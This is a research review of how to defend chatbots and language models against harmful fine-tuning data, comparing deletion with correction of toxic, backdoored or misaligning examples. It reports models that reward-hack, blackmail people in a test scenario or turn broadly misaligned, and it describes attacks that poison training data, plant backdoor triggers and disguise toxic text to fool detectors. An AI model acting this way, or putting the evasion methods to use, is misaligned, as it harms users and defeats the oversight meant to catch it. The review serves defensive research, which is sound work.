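The results for each part of the specialized dataset also suggest this. Both services were poor at recognising risk ignorance, where the harmful reply may contain no offensive words. After replacement with tailored replies, the chatbot trained with OpenAI's flags responded badly to 34.3% of risk-ignorance prompts, compared with 5.9% of biased-opinion prompts. DPO reduced these rates to 20.4% and 1.7%, but did not close the gap between them.

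### Missing 85% of one kind of harm

To find out how much bias Optimus could tolerate, the team lowered the detector's recall on purpose. They cut it to between 15% and 45% for one kind of specialized toxicity at a time and left it at its normal level for the other two. They then ran the full pipeline on Llama-2-Chat with tailored replies. The table gives the overall RTR on specialized prompts:

| Recall for the affected kind | Biased opinion affected | Risk ignorance affected | Toxicity agreement affected |
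|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 45% | 10.4% | 8.2% | 28.3% |
| 35% | 12.9% | 9.6% | 28.7% |
| 25% | 13.9% | 8.3% | 37.6% |
| 15% | 13.6% | 9.8% | 46.0% |

Cheruvu and colleagues conclude that Optimus can tolerate a loss of up to 85% of recall for a single kind of toxicity. The RTR stayed close to or below the clean chatbot's 13.1% for biased opinion and risk ignorance, but it reached 46.0% for toxicity agreement. The team points out that this is still lower than the undefended chatbot's rate of about 60%. It is also slightly worse than simple deletion with the normal detector, and more than three times their target. Even at 45% recall, the RTR was about twice the target.

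The better results for the other two kinds are also less reassuring than they look, because the overall rate can stay low even when the rate for one group of prompts is high. Judging by the separate rates the team reports in its tests of commercial detectors, about 44% of the test prompts were for toxicity agreement, 29% for biased opinion and 27% for risk ignorance. With normal recall, the overall RTR was 3.2%. Cutting recall for biased opinion to 15% raised the overall RTR by 10.4 points. If that increase came entirely from biased-opinion prompts, the rate on those prompts rose by about 36 points. The same calculation for risk ignorance gives a rise of about 24 points.

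For toxicity agreement, it gives a rise of about 97 points. Either the chatbot agreed with nearly every toxic message of this kind, or the damage spread to the other kinds of prompt. The overall figures can't show which happened, and separate rates from the stress test would be more informative.

The failure makes sense because, at 15% recall, the remaining bad replies outnumber the corrections of the same kind by almost six to one. Corrections for biased opinions may also do little to teach a chatbot not to agree with an insult.

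### Attacks on the detector

An attacker who knows about the defence may try to disguise toxic examples. Cheruvu and colleagues tested this in several ways, always assuming that the attacker could change the training data but not the detector's instructions.

In one attack, a language model reworded toxic conversations to make them look harmless while keeping their meaning. The undefended chatbot still learned the toxicity, with an RTR of 47.7% on offensive prompts and 59.8% on specialized ones. Optimus with stock replies reduced these rates to 0.2% and 1.8%. However, the rewording lowered the detector's recall by less than 3 points, so this attack did not test whether replacement works when the detector misses many examples.

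In a stronger attack, the attacker used full knowledge of the detector to find text that would mislead it. This lowered recall by about 52 percentage points, to roughly 31%. Even so, the RTR was 7.9%, compared with 47.3% without a defence. An attack aimed at the rewriter did more damage, raising the RTR slightly above the clean chatbot's.

The 7.9% is hard to reconcile with the stress test, in which a recall of 35% for toxicity agreement alone left an RTR of 28.7%. The attack's misses may have been spread over all three kinds of toxicity, so that the remaining corrections still covered each of them. The misleading text may also have made the toxic examples less effective, since the undefended chatbot's RTR was about 12 points lower than in the ordinary attack. If the first explanation is right, developers should worry less about a detector's average recall than about particular kinds of harm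 it misses. They could measure recall separately for each kind of harm they know about, though this wouldn't reveal the kinds they haven't thought of.

### A chatbot that learns from its users

Some chatbots keep training on their conversations with users. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot of this kind, and withdrew it soon afterwards because users had taught it to be abusive. Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues studied how automated accounts could do the same in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (2023). They used other chatbots to simulate the ordinary users, partly to avoid the ethical concerns of exposing people to the experiment.

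When the automated accounts interfered in 30% of conversations, a small chatbot based on BART gave toxic replies to 22.0% of harmless messages in the most effective version of the attack. BlenderBot, whose original training data emphasised empathy, did so for 7.6%. Weeks and colleagues also found that attackers could get around existing filters by slightly altering the toxic text.

They distinguished indiscriminate attacks, which make the chatbot toxic in general, from backdoor attacks, which make it toxic when a particular trigger appears in the conversation. Backdoors are harder to notice because the chatbot behaves normally the rest of the time.

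Cheruvu and colleagues repeated both attacks on the BART chatbot, using versions designed to evade filters, and compared Optimus with a filter from the 2023 work. The figures are average RTRs over five training runs:

| Defence | Backdoor, trigger present | Backdoor, ordinary messages | Indiscriminate, toxic messages | Indiscriminate, ordinary messages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 62.18% | 1.16% | 54.78% | 13.76% |
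| Filter | 15.56% | 0.16% | 18.08% | 1.70% |
| Optimus, tailored replies | 0.04% | 0.02% | 0.64% | 0.02% |

The backdoor result is especially good, perhaps because replacement keeps the trigger in the prompt and pairs it with a good reply, which directly weakens the link between the trigger and abuse. A filter only removes the examples it catches, so nothing counteracts the ones it misses. However, the experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of a better detector, and it covers only one small chatbot with simulated users. It also tests a trigger the researchers already knew, while a developer facing a real backdoor wouldn't know which words to test.

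### Comparison with StarDSS

StarDSS is a rival defence that needs no corrective examples. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shape it Up!*, designed it for training examples that mix safe and unsafe passages. A guardrail model, which is a classifier trained to recognise unsafe text, scores the reply at regular intervals as it unfolds. For each token $t$, let $s_t$ be the probability that the guardrail gives to the reply being safe so far. Training then minimises

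$$L = \sum_t \left[s_t L_{\text{imitate}}(t) + (1-s_t)\lambda L_{\text{KL}}(t)\right]$$

Here $L_{\text{imitate}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, $L_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's prediction has moved from the original model's, and $\lambda$ weights the second term. The model learns to imitate passages that the guardrail scores as safe, while training on low-scoring passages mainly keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The original model therefore replaces the rewriter as the source of good behaviour.

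StarDSS's designers tested it by fine-tuning Llama-2-Chat on entirely harmful data. They then measured how often the model responded safely to dangerous requests in AdvBench, a standard test set. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the share of safe responses from 99.8% to 3.3%, while StarDSS kept it at 99.8%.

Deletion was also sensitive to missed examples in their experiments. They trained a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on harmful data after a guardrail had deleted the examples it flagged. With a guardrail that missed 3% of the harmful examples, 79.2% of the model's AdvBench responses were safe. With one that missed 18%, only 56.4% were. StarDSS scored 89.4% and 90.2% with the same two guardrails. When misleading text in the training data raised the first guardrail's miss rate to 34%, 14.8% of responses were safe with deletion, compared with 84.6% with StarDSS.

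Cheruvu and colleagues got a very different result on their specialized dataset. With StarDSS's recommended settings, the chatbot's RTR was 54.3%, hardly better than the 59.6% without a defence, compared with 3.2% for Optimus. They attribute StarDSS's result mainly to the guardrail, which missed much of the specialized toxicity. If the guardrail gives a toxic reply a high safety score, the formula above reduces to ordinary fine-tuning on that reply.

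Training was also unstable. The StarDSS figure averages only two runs because another failed to converge, and the chatbot's perplexity rose to about 229, compared with about 6 under Optimus. A chatbot with perplexity that high predicts ordinary conversation very badly. The comparison therefore shows that the recommended settings failed on this task, but it is much weaker evidence of how a stable version would perform, perhaps with a guardrail better suited to conversation.

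The team left out several other defences because StarDSS had already outperformed them. That reason is weak here because StarDSS behaved so differently on the new data. In tests by Peng and colleagues, a method called LISA scored within a point of StarDSS on AdvBench when the developer had trusted safety data, though it learned the intended mathematics task much less well. Its performance on conversational toxicity is unknown.

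The team also compared the Llama-2-Chat detectors with an ordinary supervised filter, a published toxicity classifier that had transferred well between other datasets. The classifier's F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, was 48.9% on the offensive data and 60.2% on the specialized data. The Llama-2-Chat detectors scored 91.2% and 89.4%.

### How far the results carry over

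All three chatbots use base models from 2023 or earlier. In the main Llama experiments, the detector, the rewriter and the chatbot came from the same model family. The corrective replies may have been unusually easy for the chatbot to learn, because they resembled what its safety training had taught it to write. The test prompts came from the same collections as the toxic training data, so the low rates may not hold for kinds of abuse missing from those collections.

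Another gap for developers of general assistants is that Cheruvu and colleagues tried to stop a chatbot from learning toxicity from its fine-tuning data, but explicitly excluded preserving the base model's safety. A chatbot could reach an RTR near zero and still have become more willing to explain how to commit a crime. This is a realistic concern, since Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on even harmless instructions can weaken refusals. The exclusion also means that the AdvBench results for StarDSS and the toxicity results for Optimus measure different things.

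There appears to be no independent replication of Optimus from 2026, but newer comparisons study related problems on more recent models. *GradShield* (2026), for example, tests defences for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when a user mixes harmful examples with dialogue summaries. After training on one set of openly harmful questions and answers, the undefended model complied with 98% of harmful requests, and most of the existing defences did little to prevent this.

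One of its results suggests that a detector could miss the most damaging examples if it judges each one by how harmful it looks. Examples that gave the model a new identity looked less harmful than a set of openly harmful examples, but they raised compliance to 75%, compared with 16% for the openly harmful set.

Epifano's experiments on emergent misalignment come closest to testing replacement on newer models. The main experiment corrects only a quarter of the harmful answers and leaves the rest in the data, much as a detector with 25% recall would.

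## Is it better to correct harmful examples than to delete them?

Correction has usually worked better than deletion when only part of the harmful data was edited, but deletion may be enough when a detector finds nearly all of it. The most direct evidence comes from Epifano, who compared models trained with the same harmful answers either deleted or corrected.

### The same answers, deleted or corrected

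Epifano trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba, on 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice and an equal number of ordinary chatbot conversations. Epifano put the bad advice in random order and selected the first 10%, 25% or 50% to edit. For each share, one version of the dataset left out the selected examples, and another kept their questions but corrected the answers. Everything else stayed the same. Because the selection was random, the comparison doesn't depend on which examples a detector finds.

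Each model trained for 857 steps, regardless of the size of its dataset. Epifano trained three models on each version of the dataset, each with a different random seed, and compared models that shared a seed. The seed set the starting weights and the order of the examples. Epifano fixed the comparisons, the statistical tests and the main judge model before the runs, which left little room for picking out favourable results afterwards.

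Without any editing, the EM rate was 28.5%. The edited datasets gave these rates:

| Share of bad advice edited | EM rate after deletion | EM rate after correction | Advantage of correction, with 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% | 3.6 points (unresolved) |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% | 7.3 points (1.5 to 13.2) |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% | 12.3 points (10.0 to 14.5) |

Deleting half of the bad advice lowered the EM rate by only about 2 points, while correcting a quarter of it lowered the rate by 9.

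The interval at 25% is wide because it comes from only three pairs of models. With so few pairs, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors on either side of the average, compared with about 2 in a large sample. The p-value of 0.033 at 25% would be modest evidence by itself. The evidence at 50% is much stronger, with a p-value of 0.002, and both results were consistent across all three of Epifano's judge models. At 10%, three seeds were too few to tell whether correction helped.

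Part of the advantage could come from the proportions of the mixture. Deletion shrinks the dataset, so with a fixed number of steps the model sees the remaining bad advice more often. If the dataset starts out half harmful and the developer edits a share $d$ of the harmful examples, bad advice makes up the following share of what the model trains on:

$$\text{deletion: } \frac{1-d}{2-d} \qquad\qquad \text{correction: } \frac{1-d}{2}$$

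At 25%, this comes to 42.9% after deletion and 37.5% after correction. At 50%, it is 33.3% and 25%.

The proportion of bad advice can't be the whole explanation, though. The model with a quarter of its bad advice corrected was trained on a higher proportion of bad advice than the model with half of it deleted (37.5% compared with 33.3%), but its EM rate was about 7 points lower. The corrected answers therefore seem to counteract the bad ones that remain.

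Correction also improved the model's medical answers more than deletion did. Epifano held back 200 medical questions and had a judge score each of the models' answers from 0 to 100 against a good reference answer. Correcting a quarter of the bad advice raised the score by 17.3 points, while deleting it raised the score by 4.5. Neither brought the model close to its original quality.

A developer who relied on standard medical exam questions would have noticed neither the damage nor the improvement. On multiple-choice benchmarks, every model that Epifano checked stayed within a point of the original model's overall accuracy. But one judge scored the original model's written answers at 93 and those of the models trained on the unedited mixture at between 36 and 40.

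### Other models and other kinds of harm

Epifano repeated the comparison at 25% with another model, Google's Gemma 4 12B, and with two other kinds of harmful data:

| Setting | Deletion compared with no editing | Correction compared with deletion, with 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma, medical advice | −0.7 points | −5.1 points (−6.7 to −3.6) |
| Qwen, financial advice | −4.0 points | −14.9 points (−26.4 to −3.4) |
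| Qwen, reward hacking | −0.2 points | −21.0 points (−34.0 to −7.9) |

The first two rows are EM rates. The Gemma result is the more precise of the two, and it is the only EM result with data clear enough to conclude that deletion had practically no effect. The effect on financial advice looks larger, but its interval is so wide that the true advantage could be anywhere from small to very large.

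Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the way a task is scored instead of doing the task well. Epifano trained Qwen on 605 examples of reward hacking and 605 ordinary ones, and also on versions of this data with 151 of the hacking answers either deleted or replaced with honest attempts at the same tasks. A judge scored how much each model hacked on new tasks, from 0 to 100. Qwen scored 20.9 before this training and 63.5 after training on the unedited data. Deleting the answers did not change the score, while replacing them reversed about half of the increase.

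Epifano nevertheless calls the reward-hacking result unresolved. The plan for this experiment required an effect of at least 21.3 points, and the result fell short by 0.34. The other experiments had no such minimum, and this result would have counted as a success under their rule, so it seems reasonable to treat it as supporting evidence. However, it provides little evidence about emergent misalignment, because the hacking models gave misaligned answers to at most 1.4% of the general questions, with or without editing. The test tasks also came from the same templates as the training tasks.

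The experiments on advice all trained the smallest possible adapter on a single layer. It is unclear whether the advantage would be as large with full fine-tuning or much bigger models.

### Swapping in answers that already exist

Two other groups compared deletion with replacement in data that nobody had deliberately poisoned. For replacements, they used answers that other models had already given instead of writing corrections.

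In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), Josh Engels and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind studied three unwanted traits of the company's Gemini 3 Flash. The model sometimes doubted that the year was 2026, it blackmailed people in a contrived test scenario, and it expressed distress when users kept telling it that it was wrong. To find the source of these traits, they took a version of the model from before fine-tuning and trained it on 10,000 prompts, varying which model had written the answers.

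The trained model doubted the date and resorted to blackmail when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both traits largely disappeared when the answers came instead from the training data of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Engels and Nanda then looked for small groups of prompts responsible for each trait. For date confusion, they found 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, 540 where an answer involved roleplay.

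Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with the ones from OLMo's data removed the trait, while deleting the prompts had almost no effect. Engels and Nanda suggest that when the clearest examples of a behaviour are gone, the model learns it from related behaviour in the remaining examples instead. They add that replacing an answer changes the model more than deleting it, because the new answer still pushes the model in some direction.

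The date result is more convincing than the blackmail result. Nearly every change Engels and Nanda tried affected blackmail, including one that involved only 89 of the 10,000 prompts, so the roleplay prompts may not be special. Replacement wouldn't have helped with the third trait, the model's distress, which hardly depended on who had written the answers. Engels and Nanda present all of these results as preliminary.

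Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied an earlier model, OLMo 2 7B, that refused harmful requests on their own but complied 7.63% of the time when they came with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The model learned this during DPO, because in some of the 378,341 preference pairs the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

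Xiao and Aranguri ranked the pairs with a probe, in this case a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to the unwanted behaviour. They then either deleted the highest-ranked pairs or switched their labels, so that the refusal became the preferred answer, and trained the model again. These are the rates of harmful responses:

| Pairs edited | Deleted | Labels switched |
|---:|---:|---:|
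| 3,000 | 5.13% | 6.38% |
| 12,000 | 3.30% | 6.33% |
| 30,000 | 2.86% | 1.66% |

Switching 30,000 pairs reduced harmful responses by 78%, compared with 63% for deletion, but deletion was clearly better at the two smaller sizes. Switching also lowered the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 72.5% to 68.2%. Deletion didn't reduce accuracy.

Much of the harm from switching probably comes from pairs that were labelled correctly. When Xiao and Aranguri switched 30,000 pairs at random, the mathematics score fell by about as much. Switching a good pair trains the model to prefer the worse answer, whereas deleting it only loses one example out of hundreds of thousands. False alarms in Optimus's DPO stage do the same kind of damage.

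The right label isn't always obvious, either. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a shorter account from Goodfire, where Aranguri works, lists some of the highest-ranked pairs. One contains a request for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. Switching this pair teaches the model to refuse, which some developers would consider overcautious. A rewriter could instead produce a gentler satirical poem, but nobody tried this.

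The study's best result came from a broader kind of deletion. Twenty models had written the answers in the preference data. When Xiao and Aranguri removed every pair from the four models that contributed most to the problem, harmful responses fell by 85%, to 1.17%, with no loss in mathematics performance. If most of the harm in a dataset comes from a few sources, dropping those sources may be simpler and more effective than repairing their examples.

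### Rewriting unsafe web pages

Developers can also replace harmful text much earlier, during pretraining, when a model learns from a huge collection of web pages. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, compared filtering with rewriting at this stage. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and had Llama-3.1-8B rewrite the moderately unsafe ones to explain the dangers and the context. In one example, a bare web page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong.

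They then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the data. Every model next received ordinary chat and safety training, followed by fine-tuning on mathematics problems, which tends to weaken refusals. Finally, they measured how often each model complied with harmful requests.

The model trained on unfiltered web text complied 38.8% of the time. The model trained only on the safest pages did worse, at 43.8%. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen unsafe material doesn't learn how to respond to it. The rate fell to 33.6% when the training data included the rewritten pages. It fell to 25.1% when the researchers also turned the most harmful pages into conversations in which someone refuses a harmful request, and to 20.0% when they added educational texts about why such requests are wrong.

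This supports replacement, but the comparison is harder to interpret than Epifano's. Each step added a new kind of text to the previous ones, so the order may matter. The refusal conversations also resemble the test, which measures whether the model refuses. The fairest comparison is probably between the safest pages alone and the same pages plus the rewritten ones, a difference of about 10 points.

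In a follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when in pretraining a model first saw the rewritten text and refusals. One model saw them from the start, two others saw only safe pages for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining, and the last saw only safe pages throughout.

Before any chat training, the model trained only on safe pages was the least safe of the four. With the usual way of generating text, the models that started on the new material after 20% or 60% of training were the safest. After the mathematics fine-tuning, starting at 20% worked best. The team also tested a way of generating text that steers away from what the model associates with a warning tag, and this worked best when the new material was included from the start.

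A later start also means less corrective material overall, so the experiment doesn't fully separate timing from quantity. Sam and colleagues note that more material didn't consistently make the models safer, which suggests that timing has some effect of its own. They suspect that a model benefits from learning general language first, but they didn't test this. Either way, the result weakens the case for relying on filtering alone during pretraining.

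### When the detector finds almost everything

The strongest evidence for deletion comes from Rosser and Lee (2026), in *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect*. Despite the title, deletion completely eliminated measured misalignment in one of their experiments. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, then used several methods to choose 6,000 examples to delete:

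| Method for choosing what to delete | Harmful examples deleted | Harmful examples left | EM rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No deletion | 0% | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| Random choice | 50.3% | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activation comparison | 67.6% | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Judge model | 97.3% | 163 | 0.00% |
| Known labels | 100% | 0 | 0.00% |

EK-FAC uses gradients to estimate how much each example influenced the model's behaviour. The activation method compares the changes that training made inside the model. The probe is a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input, and the judge is a language model that scores each example.

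After the judge's deletions, 163 harmful examples remained, just under 3% of the data, and none of the 800 test answers were misaligned. The true rate of misalignment could still be as high as about 0.4%, but correction could have lowered it very little further. Correction might still have taught the model to give better financial advice, which Rosser and Lee didn't measure.

A recall of 97% is plausible for obviously bad advice. When Epifano asked a judge model to pick the 685 most harmful examples from the medical mixture, 684 were bad advice. Detectors can also pick out harmful examples that are on the same subject as the harmless ones. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, and an existing safety classifier separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998. But detectors can do far worse on subtler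 harm, as they did in Optimus's tests on replies that overlook signs of distress.

Deleting only some of the harmful examples can leave most of the misalignment in place. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers to general questions misaligned. Deleting a random 20% of the advice barely changed this. Training on a random 5%, or about 300 examples, produced roughly as much misalignment as training on all of it, while training on 1% produced little.

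This would explain why deletion did so little in Epifano's experiments. If a few hundred examples are enough to cause nearly the full effect, deleting a quarter or even half of several thousand still leaves more than enough. This is an inference from one experiment to another, and the exact numbers won't carry over because the career data contained no ordinary conversations to dilute it.

Choosing the examples more carefully helped only somewhat. Paulo and colleagues ranked examples by influence using a gradient-based method. Deleting the most influential 20% lowered the misalignment rate from 45% to about 40%, while deleting the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports larger benefits in Qwen2.5-7B, where deleting the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced an "evil" trait across several datasets.

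Such rankings can also fail. Epifano tested several ways to predict how much deleting a group of examples would change the model. The best method's predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the real changes for the groups used to develop it, but −0.05 for new random groups, which is no better than guessing. Random groups differ little in how much bad advice they contain, so this was a difficult test. Still, the scoring took about 12 hours on a high-end GPU, while using a judge model to rate the content cost a few dollars.

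The judge's ratings also helped in choosing which examples to correct. Correcting the quarter of the medical advice that the judge rated most harmful lowered the EM rate by 3.5 points more than correcting a random quarter. The extra reduction was 2.2 points for Gemma, and there was none for financial advice. A developer who can correct only some of the examples should probably start with the worst ones, but shouldn't expect a large benefit from doing so.

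Rosser and Lee's results seem to conflict with Epifano's. Their probe left more than 1,400 harmful examples in place, about 24% of the remaining data, but the EM rate still fell by 86%. In Epifano's experiment, deleting half of the bad advice left 33% of the data harmful and changed very little. One likely reason is that the probe removed the most damaging examples, whereas Epifano deleted at random. Rosser and Lee also retrained on a dataset half the original size, probably with fewer training steps, whereas Epifano kept the number of steps constant. Even random deletion lowered the EM rate by about 5 points in Rosser and Lee's experiment.

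### When editing the data changes nothing

Rosser and Lee chose their title because of a second set of experiments. They took a version of OLMo 3 7B that hadn't yet been trained as a chatbot and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples from its usual chat training. They then tried to remove seven behaviours by deleting the examples that seemed most responsible for each. The behaviours included using bold text, showing a left-leaning political slant, and telling users that their feelings are valid.

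For six of the seven behaviors, deleting the top 10% of examples generally worked no better than deleting 10% at random. About 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", but deleting 50 times that many examples didn't stop the model from using such phrases. The exception was refusing harmful requests, which became less common.

Replacement also failed to reduce a model's use of bold text. Asterisks mark bold text in the training data, so it is easy to find. Rosser and Lee removed the asterisks and left the rest of each answer unchanged, in effect correcting every example for this one feature. The resulting model used bold text in as many of its answers as before.

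This is a counterexample to the idea that replacing the bad part of an answer will fix the behaviour. But it is a single experiment on a harmless habit, and the result may depend on which part of the data they edited. The correction was also unusually narrow, since removing asterisks leaves an answer almost identical. In Epifano's experiments, the rewriter changed the substance of the advice.

### Teaching a behaviour or bringing it out

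Rosser and Lee suggest that fine-tuning taught their model few of these behaviours. The model may already have learned them earlier, as part of learning how AI assistants write, and fine-tuning may only have brought them out by making it act like an assistant. If so, almost any chat data would have the same effect, and deleting the examples that show the behaviour most clearly would achieve little.

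They tested this by fine-tuning the model only on coding problems. Every behaviour except refusal still appeared, though some were weaker. Refusals increased only when they added back examples that the judge or the probe had linked to refusing. This fits the idea that the model had learned to refuse from fine-tuning, so deleting the relevant examples could remove that behaviour.

The distinction doesn't predict every result. In another of their tests, fine-tuning also seemed to have taught the model to tell users that their feelings are valid, but the behavior was still hard to remove by deleting examples. And emergent misalignment seems to bring out something already in the model, given the evidence for an existing "toxic persona" feature, yet deletion removed the misalignment when the judge found nearly all of the harmful examples.

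Deletion may work only if the remaining data doesn't produce the behaviour. None of these studies tested this inference directly, but it accounts for most of their results. Ordinary conversations don't make a model broadly misaligned, so deletion succeeds once almost all the bad advice is gone. Almost any chat data makes a model write like an assistant, so deleting a few thousand examples doesn't stop it from using bold text. Gemini's other answers may be enough to bring out its confusion about dates, even without the prompts that mention a date.

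On this account, correction has an advantage over deletion whenever some of the data that produces the behaviour remains, because a corrected answer trains the model against that behaviour. The bold-text experiment is the hardest to explain this way, because answers without any bold text should also have weakened the habit but didn't. Perhaps the headings, lists and tone of those answers had a stronger effect than the missing bold text.

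Deletion is most clearly better than correction when the harm lies in what the model knows. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models pretrained on data from which dangerous biology had been filtered out. After fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of papers on the subject, these models had learned some of it but still did noticeably worse on a test of hazardous knowledge than models without the filtering. The gap tends to last because models can't easily learn this kind of information from ordinary text. An accurate description of a dangerous method also contains no error to correct. A rewriter could make the passage vaguer or add a warning, but any useful detail it kept would still be harmful.

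## Which part of a corrective example does the work?

When a rewriter corrects a piece of bad medical advice, several things change at once. The wording is new, the facts are right, and the dataset ends up with one more good answer than it would have after deletion. Any of these could explain why correction lowers the EM rate more than deletion does. Epifano trained further models to separate the explanations, with three seeds for each version of the data:

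| Change to the training data | Examples changed | EM rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 28.5% |
| Bad advice reworded | 685 | 29.6% |
| Bad advice replaced with the dataset's own good answers | 685 | 25.1% |
| Bad advice corrected by the rewriter | 685 | 24.8% |
| Bad advice deleted | 1,712 | 26.8% |
| Deleted, with human answers to unrelated questions added | 1,712 | 26.3% |
| Deleted, with correct answers to new medical questions added | 1,712 | 23.1% |
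| Deleted, with the rewriter's answers to unrelated questions added | 1,712 | 21.8% |
| Bad advice corrected by the rewriter | 1,712 | 19.5% |

### New wording or new content

In the rewording test, the rewriter had to rephrase 685 bad answers while keeping every claim, including the false ones. The EM rate rose by 1.2 points (95% interval −1.0 to +3.3), though it should have fallen if new wording alone were enough.

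Epifano calls this result unresolved because three seeds are too few to show whether rewording has a small effect of its own. But rewording alone doesn't appear to explain the full benefit of correction. Correcting the same 685 answers lowered the EM rate by 3.7 points, and the interval for rewording excludes a drop that large.

A judge model rated the reworded advice about as bad as the original (82.9 out of 100, compared with 81.6), but nobody checked the individual claims, and some became stronger. In one answer, "often considered harmless" became "completely safe". This could matter if a model learns misalignment partly from the confidence of bad advice.

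### False facts or false confidence

Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, looked for the words in bad medical advice that contribute most to emergent misalignment. They used the same 6,849 answers as Epifano. They scored each token by how much its probability rose when they applied an adapter that other researchers had trained on this kind of advice. They then fine-tuned small new models on the answers, keeping the highest-scoring 40% of tokens as context but leaving them out of the loss.

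In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, this lowered the EM rate from 8.6% to 0.4%, while leaving out a random 40% of tokens lowered it only to 8.0%. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the first method lowered the rate from 4.5% to 0.1%, while leaving out random tokens raised it to 6.4%.

Many of the high-scoring tokens in the Llama experiment were words of reassurance, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe", and few were medical terms. Masud and Parvez suggest that the harm comes more from unwarranted certainty than from the medical content.

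The evidence for this is still limited. In Qwen, controlling for how predictable each word was mostly removed the link with reassuring words. The high-scoring tokens were also harder to predict than random ones, so leaving them out removed more of the training signal than leaving out random ones would. The Llama model's perplexity on unseen bad advice was 12.5, compared with 6.3 after ordinary fine-tuning, so it had learned less of the bad advice overall. Each result comes from a single training run.

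Confidence alone doesn't identify harmful examples either, because good answers are often confident too. Epifano found a direction in Qwen's activations that, when strengthened, made the model's advice more reckless. The direction tracked confident, concrete instructions more than harm, and it only weakly separated bad advice from ordinary chat, with an AUC of 0.615.

A correction usually changes both the claim and how confidently it is stated. Neither study trained one model on false advice in hesitant language and another on true advice in the original brash tone, which could separate the effects of the two changes.

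### Who writes the correct answer

The medical dataset came with a good answer to each question, which GPT-4o had written alongside the bad one. Using these answers instead of the rewriter's gave almost the same EM rate, 25.1% compared with 24.8%. This suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on anything specific to the rewriter's corrections. However, the interval for the difference runs from −2.5 to +3.1 points, which is wide compared with the 3.7-point effect of correction at this dose.

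Who wrote the answers mattered more when the questions had nothing to do with medicine. Epifano replaced 1,712 pieces of bad medical advice with the same number of answers to questions about home improvement, bicycles, the outdoors and pets. The questions came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. One version of the dataset used the human answers that the askers had accepted, and another used the rewriter's answers to the same questions.

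The human answers left the EM rate at 26.3%, about the same as deletion alone. The rewriter's answers lowered it to 21.8%. The 4.5-point difference was clear with two of the three judge models and unresolved with the third.

Epifano attributes the reduction to correct data, but that can't be the whole explanation if the accepted human answers were also mostly correct, as seems likely. The rewriter's answers may have helped because of their tone or structure, or because they resembled what Qwen would have written before it learned the bad advice, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

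In a third version, the rewriter was told to answer as a careful, honest and harm-avoiding assistant that is still helpful. This lowered the EM rate by only another 0.85 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2), so asking explicitly for safety reduced it by at most about two points on these questions. It might matter more for medical corrections, but the standard instructions for those already required safe answers, so there is no version without that requirement to compare against.

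### Whether the prompt has to match

Correct answers to other medical questions gave about half the benefit of correcting the harmful examples. In this test, Epifano replaced the 1,712 bad answers and their questions with 1,712 correct answers to newly generated medical questions. Dataset size and the share of bad advice were the same as after correction, so neither can explain the difference in EM rates.

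The EM rate was 3.7 points higher than after correction, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.010), and the models' medical answers scored 6.6 points lower. When Epifano repeated the comparison with three more seeds, the EM rate was 6.6 points higher than after correction, but the results varied more between seeds, so the difference was not significant (p = 0.11).

Even if the gap is real, it may not come from matching the prompts. The rewriter generated the new questions from three examples at a time, so they may have been less varied than the originals. It also had a mistake to respond to when correcting an answer, but none for the new questions.

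In the reward-hacking experiment, matching the corrective examples to the hacked tasks made no visible difference. Adding honest attempts at other tasks lowered the hacking score by 22.2 points compared with only deleting the hacking answers, about as much as replacing those answers with honest attempts at the same tasks. But all the tasks came from 34 templates, so the "other" tasks were often nearly the same as the hacked ones.

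The choice of prompts seems to matter more when a behaviour is tied to a recognisable subject. In Engels and Nanda's experiments at Google DeepMind, using Gemini's answers for only the 734 prompts involving dates, and OLMo's for the rest, was enough to make the model doubt that the year was 2026. Changing the answers to other groups of prompts affected this trait no more than the size of each group would suggest. Correct answers on other subjects may therefore do little to change a trait like this one.

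### Adding good answers without deleting anything

Epifano also added the safety-instructed Stack Exchange answers to the original dataset without removing any of the bad medical advice. The EM rate fell from 28.5% to 22.7%. This drop was about 64% as large as the one from correcting a quarter of the bad advice.

Dilution alone is an unlikely explanation. The EM rate was about 4 points lower than after deletion, even though bad advice made up slightly more of this dataset (44% versus 43%).

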